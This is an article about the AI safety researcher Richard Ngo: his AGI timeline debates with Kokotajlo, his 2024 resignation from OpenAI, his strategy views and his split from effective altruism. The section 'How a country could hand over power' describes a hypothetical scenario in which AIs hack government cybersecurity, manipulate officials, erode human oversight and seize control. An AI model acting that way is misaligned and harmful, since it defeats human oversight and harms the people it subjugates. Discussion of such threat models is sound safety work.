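Ngo told Hsu that dates for AGI and "p(doom)", a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, are both ill-defined. He said that someone in 1500 trying to predict the date of the Industrial Revolution could hardly have said what they were predicting. Some people define doom as losing most of the resources humanity could ever have had, but many would be content to stay in the solar system. Others define it as everyone dying, but disagree about whether uploading a mind to a computer counts as death. Ngo thinks that understanding doom well enough to give it a probability would be about half the work of preventing it.

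He suggested asking instead how likely the world is to stay normal, meaning that the next few decades bring less change than the last century did. He expects far more change than that, and finds it very hard to say whether it will go well. He also warned against concluding from the confusion over definitions that general intelligence is impossible or that humanity is safe.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, also finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" slippery, and proposes measuring AI's effects on the physical world. She asks how many times faster fields like batteries and robotics would progress, compared with the old human pace, once AI could do all of their scientists' intellectual work. People could check such a forecast without agreeing on what AGI is.

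### No superintelligence within eight years

In autumn 2026, Ngo predicted that there would be no superintelligence within eight years, but that, barring a long pause, AI would progress so fast that people with short timelines would seem to have been right. He expected this to repeat what happened to Jan Leike, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic) and a few others, who had predicted about eight years earlier that AGI would probably exist by 2026. Ngo wrote that they had been more right about the speed of progress than almost anyone expected, but still wrong, because no AI could reliably replace a typical white-collar worker.

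Kokotajlo strongly disagreed. He argued that if someone gives a 50% chance of AGI by a certain year, its failure to arrive is no more surprising than losing a coin toss. He would count a miss heavily against forecasters only once the date by which they were 80% or 90% sure of AGI had passed. He thought the short-timeline forecasters had clearly done better than people who had expected medium or long timelines. Another reader asked whether Amodei and Leike had said AGI by now was certain or only plausible, since the weaker claim would have held up well.

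Ngo replied that this would be fair if everyone had a fixed idea of AGI and was only guessing when it would arrive, but that the idea keeps changing. AI has improved much faster than expected on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the answer, and most people take this as a sign that the singularity is near. Ngo thinks they should also conclude that AI is far more "jagged" than leaders of the AI safety community expected, superhuman at some things and poor at others. They may therefore be confused about what they are forecasting. This is a broader version of a point he made to Yudkowsky in 2021, that narrow AIs kept solving grand challenges once thought to need general intelligence.

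Jaggedness also counts against his framework, which measures ability on a single scale. An AI that can prove a famous conjecture but can't be trusted to run a small business has no obvious value of t. If the concept being forecast is so confused, it is odd to be definite about when anyone will achieve it. Ngo can reply that today's AI falls short even of weak definitions of AGI, but that doesn't establish when superintelligence will arrive.

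Kokotajlo said that he might agree with the prediction, though perhaps not in the ways that matter. Humans might stay ahead only at a few things, like knowing what it is to be human, much as chimpanzees may still be better than us at judging the distance between branches. AIs could still take over the world. Ngo said he didn't mean technicalities of that kind. He had in mind something close to another future Kokotajlo had sketched, in which the world became very strange without true superintelligence. Ngo would put it a few years later, with more change in the physical world and less in AI research.

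Ngo plans to list wild abilities, such as removing a mountain within a week or designing a tree that launches itself into space, and to ask people how AI would develop them step by step. He suspects many people use "the singularity" as a reason to stop thinking at that point.

Another commenter doubted that AI could keep accelerating for ten years without a singularity. Some of today's exponential trends, such as the growth of AI companies' revenue, would have to level off in that time, and the world would then feel slower.

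### Evidence from late 2026

Many forecasters moved in the opposite direction that November. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, long associated with the view that the transition would be gradual, warned that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains why he now expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

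These people read much of the same evidence and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The underlying evidence is still substantial. METR spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Patel cites its findings as a sign that AI is already dramatically accelerating AI progress. He changed his mind partly because of AI's progress on verifiable tasks. He expects automated AI research to produce so much progress in a single year that AIs could match the best experts in every field as early as 2027, which is hard to reconcile with gradual progress over 10 to 15 years. But this is a forecast, and faster research at one AI company doesn't show that a model can run an ordinary business without being cheated.

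Other observations look more like what Ngo describes. One commenter on his prediction noted that AI can settle famous mathematical problems but hasn't produced a matching run of scientific breakthroughs. The commenter's explanation was that AI excels at finding proofs with mostly existing techniques, but does badly at work that combines information from many fields, such as scientific research or running a business. Another found the gap between AI's measured ability and its effect on the world strange, and wasn't persuaded that the bottlenecks exposed by each automated step fully explain it. These are impressions, not measurements, but even Patel accepts part of the argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic abilities to learn. New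 models also don't improve in every respect. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

Kokotajlo's side can accept all of this if AI research is something jagged AIs do well. The AIs could then automate the research first and use it to fix their other weaknesses. A commenter who expects AGI very soon said that researchers now need to tell a model fairly little before it produces better work than they would have alone, and that the amount keeps falling. The commenter saw no sign that the easy improvements were running out and bet that models would learn the rest quickly, but conceded that this wasn't guaranteed. If models still lack the ability to combine ideas from many fields, that ability could be the slowest to arrive.

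Recent forecasting records support Ngo on the direction of the error but not its size. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Most people had expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress, and what they promised in six months took between six and 18. If forecasts of superintelligence in 2028 slipped by the same proportion, it would still arrive well within Ngo's eight years. But short-range forecasts may be a poor guide here, because the last and hardest abilities could take much longer than earlier ones.

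The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, likewise separates the direction of AI progress from claims about its speed and scale. Someone can accept the direction and still be very unsure of the date. Erdil, one of the better-known sceptics of a rapid takeoff, has a median of 2040 for full automation, but even he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Ngo calls his own view a "default expectation", which allows that he may be wrong, but he gave no probability, and a flat "we won't" is more confident than the evidence justifies.

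## Why did he leave OpenAI, and how has his strategy changed?

At OpenAI, Ngo was an in-house futurist on the governance team, forecasting AI's capabilities and risks. He told Hsu that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had contacted him on Facebook, and that the two met fairly regularly once he had the job. He had a lot of intellectual freedom, and he doubts he could have created such an unusual role at DeepMind, where academic credentials counted for more.

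Ngo was at OpenAI in November 2023, when its board fired Altman, who returned after a brief power struggle. He was still there in 2024, when the public learned that the company had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Ngo recalls that some colleagues defended these agreements as reasonably normal for a hedge fund, and others answered that OpenAI was supposed to have much higher standards. Hsu, who has known Altman for years, argued that anyone who runs a large organisation has to be Machiavellian at times, even when pursuing altruistic ends. Ngo thought this was somewhat true, but he also thought that people who believe they are about to gain enormous power should meet the standards we expect of generals and political leaders.

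### The resignation

Ngo resigned on 13 November 2024, in a Slack message to colleagues that he also posted on X. Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission* quotes much of it. "There was no single main driver of my decision," he wrote. He still had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. He thought the company was well on track to make AGI, but he and others had gradually realised how much harder it was to help AGI "go well", especially to prevent existential risks.

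He also said in the message that he had "really enjoyed" his time at the company and planned to do mostly independent research on governance and alignment, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He asked his colleagues to act with integrity as the stakes rose, and to be clear about when their decisions actually served the mission.

Ngo didn't say which events he had questions about. The attempt to remove Altman and the agreements with departing staff both fall within the period, but linking them to his decision is an inference. Transformer called his departure "particularly symbolic" and listed it among many exits by safety-minded staff. Ngo's boss, Miles Brundage, had left about three weeks earlier, and Jan Leike had left that spring, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Data Center Dynamics headline attributes Ngo's resignation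 to OpenAI's departure from its mission, whereas Ngo wrote about how hard that mission was to serve.

### A race among careful companies

By 2026 Ngo had a broader explanation of what had gone wrong. He told Hsu and his colleagues that each new AGI company had taken AGI more seriously than the last, and had also claimed to care more about safety. The claims were true in measurable ways, since OpenAI put more effort into safety per employee than DeepMind did, and Anthropic more than OpenAI. But people who take AGI seriously are also much better at building it, so each company advanced the technology faster. Ngo thinks it would probably have been better for Elon Musk to do nothing than to help found OpenAI. When asked which lab leader he would choose to win the race, he picked Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who entered it first and seems to him the least single-minded.

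The usual defence of these companies is that somebody would have built AGI anyway, so it is better for cautious people to lead. Ngo's history isn't enough to refute this, because nobody knows what would have happened if they had stayed out. But he remembers DeepMind's leaders doubting that language alone could produce intelligence. If they did, OpenAI probably brought large language models forward by some years, which counts against the defence. In the companies' favour, Ngo regards the study of neural networks' inner workings as one of the two most central kinds of alignment research, and he credits Anthropic's team with some of the more fundamental work on it.

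He is less impressed by most of the safety research that companies do. One example is "weak-to-strong generalization", an OpenAI project that used weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Ngo finds it hard to see how it could have led to much progress even if it had succeeded. He allows that less principled methods may be more directly useful, and that there may be no time for anything else if superintelligence arrives sooner than he expects.

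### Politics at full scale

Ngo had begun to rethink the safety movement's strategy before he resigned. Shortly before the US election of November 2024, he gave a talk in Boston, which he later published as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025). It divides the movement's history into three periods. From about 2005 to 2013, a few people worked out the main ideas. Then they started acting on those ideas by founding organisations and funding research. Now their actions can affect whole countries.

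He thinks the third period needs different habits. A startup founder can chase a huge success because the worst outcome is usually bankruptcy, but someone shaping AI regulation can do as much harm as good. Politics also has few clear ethical boundaries, so rules against lying and fraud won't cover all bad conduct. Ngo therefore wants people who do the right things for the right reasons, and is wary of giving sensitive work to people driven by guilt or a feeling they must personally save the world.

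He used environmentalism as a cautionary example, claiming that it had "caused climate change" by blocking nuclear power, though he told the audience to take such claims about 80% as strongly as he made them. He could imagine AI safety doing similar damage. Restrictions on open models, which anyone can download, might slow research into how they work, and badly designed rules might stop companies from using new safety techniques. One reader, Noosphere89, replied that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing climate change. Another, Raemon, thought advice to be virtuous didn't tell anyone what to do, because so much depends on which virtues.

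Ngo also wanted the movement to understand the forces that will shape the next few decades of politics. His model had two such forces. He argued that technology makes talented people far more powerful and that bureaucracy keeps growing. He used the growth of bureaucracy to explain why the American economy had grown faster than Europe's.

A reader checked that explanation against population figures. From 2000 to 2022, the US economy grew by about 55% and the EU's by 35%, but the US population grew by about 20% and the EU's by 5%. With the EU's population growth, the US economy would have grown by roughly 36% (1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36), so regulation explains almost none of the gap. Ngo had warned that he was far outside his expertise, and he later marked another of his graphs as incorrect. He is surely right that AI policy depends on political forces, but his theory is hard to test because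 it is broad enough to fit to events easily.

He reasons about jobs in a similar way. He suspects many people already earn their living largely through political and social ties, for example in legally required posts or on government contracts that are hard to change. If so, AI might gradually enlarge that part of the economy instead of causing sudden mass unemployment. He admits he has no hard numbers.

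### Bioweapons and central control

In the talk, Ngo described two groups of people who worry about AI. The first fears that AI will let a few people do enormous damage, for instance with a bioweapon, and wants central control. The second fears that whoever controls AI will control everyone else, and wants to spread that control widely. He associated the first group with Democrats and the second with Republicans, and worried that AI safety would split the same way.

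One commenter pointed out that the match is imperfect, because the American left has been campaigning against the power of big technology companies. Another accused Ngo of believing what Musk says about decentralisation. Ngo agreed that he should have separated what people profess from what they want, since some may support decentralisation only until they can centralise power themselves.

Ngo has since argued that the safety movement would be better placed if it had been more willing to say what it believed and hadn't sided with Democrats in a way that alienated Trump's supporters. A reader replied that the movement was doing reasonably well, since bills such as the FRONTIER Act had sponsors in both parties. No such bill had become law by early December 2026.

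He told Hsu that people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, had chosen bioweapons as a respectable way to explain AI risk because terrorists with a virus are easy to understand. But the natural defence against such terrorists is to consolidate power over AI, which would leave all of that power in one place for a misaligned AI to take. Ngo would prefer people to say what they actually believe, even if only a few take it seriously and everyone else laughs. Hsu thought that generals or the audience at Davos would then stop listening.

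Bioweapons would be a real danger, however, even if no AI ever had goals of its own, and some defences against them, such as better vaccines, give nobody more control over AI. Ngo's warning applies best to plans that would put all advanced AI under one company or agency. Noosphere89 accepts even that risk because he thinks survival may require restricting open models and centralising AI development, so the movement should be ready to win power struggles.

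Ngo had argued against that attitude in an earlier essay, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. When people try to control others, it usually backfires, which makes them more worried and leads them to seek still more control. He advised them to make contributions that will help if the wider world cooperates. He expects the world to become more cooperative, because growing AI capabilities will frighten more people into joining the coalition. But his advice offers little protection if a determined minority refuses to cooperate.

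### Pausing

Ngo said a pause on AI development "sounds good" if someone can design a good mechanism for it. It would have to handle a great deal of power without being easy to corrupt, and he wishes people spent more time on that problem. He expects political will to build as the public becomes more frightened of AI, but he is much less sure which policies it will end up supporting.

He concentrates on less blunt measures. In the talk he proposed looking beyond the governance of AI to governance *with* AI. A government might follow strict principles about where and how it could use AI, and within them use it to work more efficiently or to give a neutral opinion in a political dispute. He compared the safeguards he had in mind to the checks and balances in the US Constitution, and thought an agency that could veto new AI systems would not be enough.

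But he also said he didn't know what this would look like. It can't replace a pause if the danger is only a few years away. And even a corruptible pause can be an improvement, because without one the power stays with companies that are corruptible too. The better reason for caution is that emergency powers over AI might long outlast the emergency and be as useful to an AI as to a dictator.

### How a country could hand over power

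When one of Hsu's colleagues asked for a plausible disaster, Ngo described one that begins with a political conflict inside a single country. The conflict would be between the Communist Party elite and everybody else in China, or probably between Republicans and Democrats in the United States. People trying to resolve the conflict use AIs more and more widely in the government and give them more authority.

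These AIs can work on their own for long periods and are better than any human at skills like persuasion and hacking. They come to control most important policies in practice. Human oversight gradually shrinks, partly because the AIs compromise the government's cybersecurity and partly because they are extremely persuasive to the officials around them. There may be no single moment at which humanity loses control.

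Policy then increasingly pushes people out of the economy, while copies of the AIs consolidate their hold on one institution after another. Ngo thinks such AIs could be kind but unwilling to trust humans, actively sadistic, or anything in between. He expects them to repress people as a dictator might, perhaps forcing them to do jobs the AIs can't yet do. The AIs might kill many people, or let them live with very little power.

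This is close to the slower of the two routes to disaster in his 2020 report, with a political motive added. The failure of human coordination, one of that report's four factors, also becomes mainly a domestic matter. Ngo doesn't think the interests of the United States and China clash very deeply, because neither wants to colonise the world or rule the other's population. They might still race each other if they thought superintelligence would be quickly decisive. He suspects that internal divisions will be harder to overcome, especially for Americans, but he called this a hypothesis.

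A deeply divided country might also be harder to capture. Each side has good reason to inspect the other's AIs, and opponents can easily attack an official who looks manipulated. The scenario requires either that the AIs defeat that scrutiny or that the side in power shuts its rivals out first. Ngo doesn't specify which in his description.

The scenario also makes his hopes for governing with AI look riskier, because both involve a government that uses AI throughout its work, sometimes to settle political disputes. They differ only in the checks, which nobody has designed yet.

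### From persuasion to research

Ngo says one of the biggest changes in his approach is that he no longer writes papers in the hope of persuading someone else to solve the problem. He told Hsu and his colleagues that the instinctive response to a problem like AI risk is to pass it to someone more competent. Many people thought things would be fine once they had convinced eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. All three now work on the danger or warn about it, but the problem remains.

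He thinks people mostly discuss p(doom) and timelines to win others over. He would now rather find the few people who hear an idea, such as his theory of subagents, and get curious enough to pursue it. He also admires how Dominic Cummings, the strategist behind the Brexit campaign, worked out what drove British politics and then acted on it. He said the achievement was impressive whether or not Brexit was good.

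Persuasion has achieved more than this suggests. Warnings from famous scientists made it easier for politicians to take AI risk seriously. Most of the measures Ngo might favour would need wide support, and he also needs an audience for his theory of subagents.

Independence suits the work he wants to do. He thinks academic papers force researchers to adopt a clean formalism too early, even if it is the wrong one. He believes they should start with vague concepts and gradually make them precise. He hopes to think "unpublishable thoughts" for long enough that they lead to publishable ones, and would like to keep working this way indefinitely.

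He has also rethought the argument about whether the safety movement should ostracise people who do capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. He now believes that both sides, including his own, should first have asked whether anyone can draw a clear line between capabilities research and alignment research. If the two are very similar, it is hard to treat one as extremely good and the other as extremely bad. In 2024 he had described alignment research as what machine learning becomes when people try to be incredibly principled or scientific about it. By that description, a single discovery could make AI both easier to understand and more powerful. Some cases are still clear, since testing whether a model deceives its users is quite different from finding a cheaper way to train a larger one.

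### Leaving effective altruism

Ngo discovered effective altruism through a blog post in 2010 or 2011. In his 2024 talk at an effective altruism conference, he spoke of his deep affection for the AI safety community. He has since disengaged from effective altruism, and says he is sceptical of both its original spirit and its later focus on AI.

One reason is its reliance on cost-effectiveness. Ngo thinks the concept isn't very useful in AI safety, where talent is scarcer than money and funders struggle to recognise good research even in hindsight. Much of the difficulty is in avoiding work that does more harm than good. Some people calculate that AI safety does far more good per dollar than giving cash to the poor. He says a communist could show the same about a proletarian revolution, because in both cases their worldview determines the answer before they calculate anything. Donors still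 have to choose between projects, though, and a rough estimate at least lets other people see the assumptions.

He also objects to the habit of choosing allies by whether they are "value-aligned". He finds it plausible that Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and went to prison for fraud, sincerely shared most of the movement's stated principles. But Bankman-Fried lacked the ordinary ethics that the movement took for granted.

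Ngo favors relying more on instincts such as honesty, even when nobody can calculate their long-run effects. A critic replied that people have good reason to trust their instincts about their own lives, but much less reason to trust them about the distant future. Ngo answered that evolution also shaped our instincts for cooperating in groups, and that the safety movement can learn from what has already backfired.

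He also worries about money and power. He thinks Anthropic has become the implicit financial and cultural centre of effective altruism, and that the rest of the movement may end up mainly supplying it with recruits. He has also said that Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, withdrew his invitation to a fundraising dinner after he told its staff that he doubted some of their recommendations. He wasn't sure this was wrong by the normal standards of philanthropy, but he expects such choices to give funders a distorted picture over time. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to one of his posts, rejects his remedy of better community norms. It argues that safety researchers should work with money and power because investment in AI is on the scale of a whole civilisation.

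In 2026 Ngo accepted a research job at Resolution, a new alignment organisation. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the announcement *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. Ngo says Resolution withdrew the offer after he told its leaders about a politics curriculum he was running, because they feared that an early hire with his publicly expressed opinions would make it harder to recruit other researchers. Some readers thought an organisation doing such sensitive research should be able to resist that kind of pressure, while others found some of his public conduct distasteful and the decision reasonable. Ngo concluded that he should have thought much harder before accepting, given what he considers the poor record of large alignment organisations.
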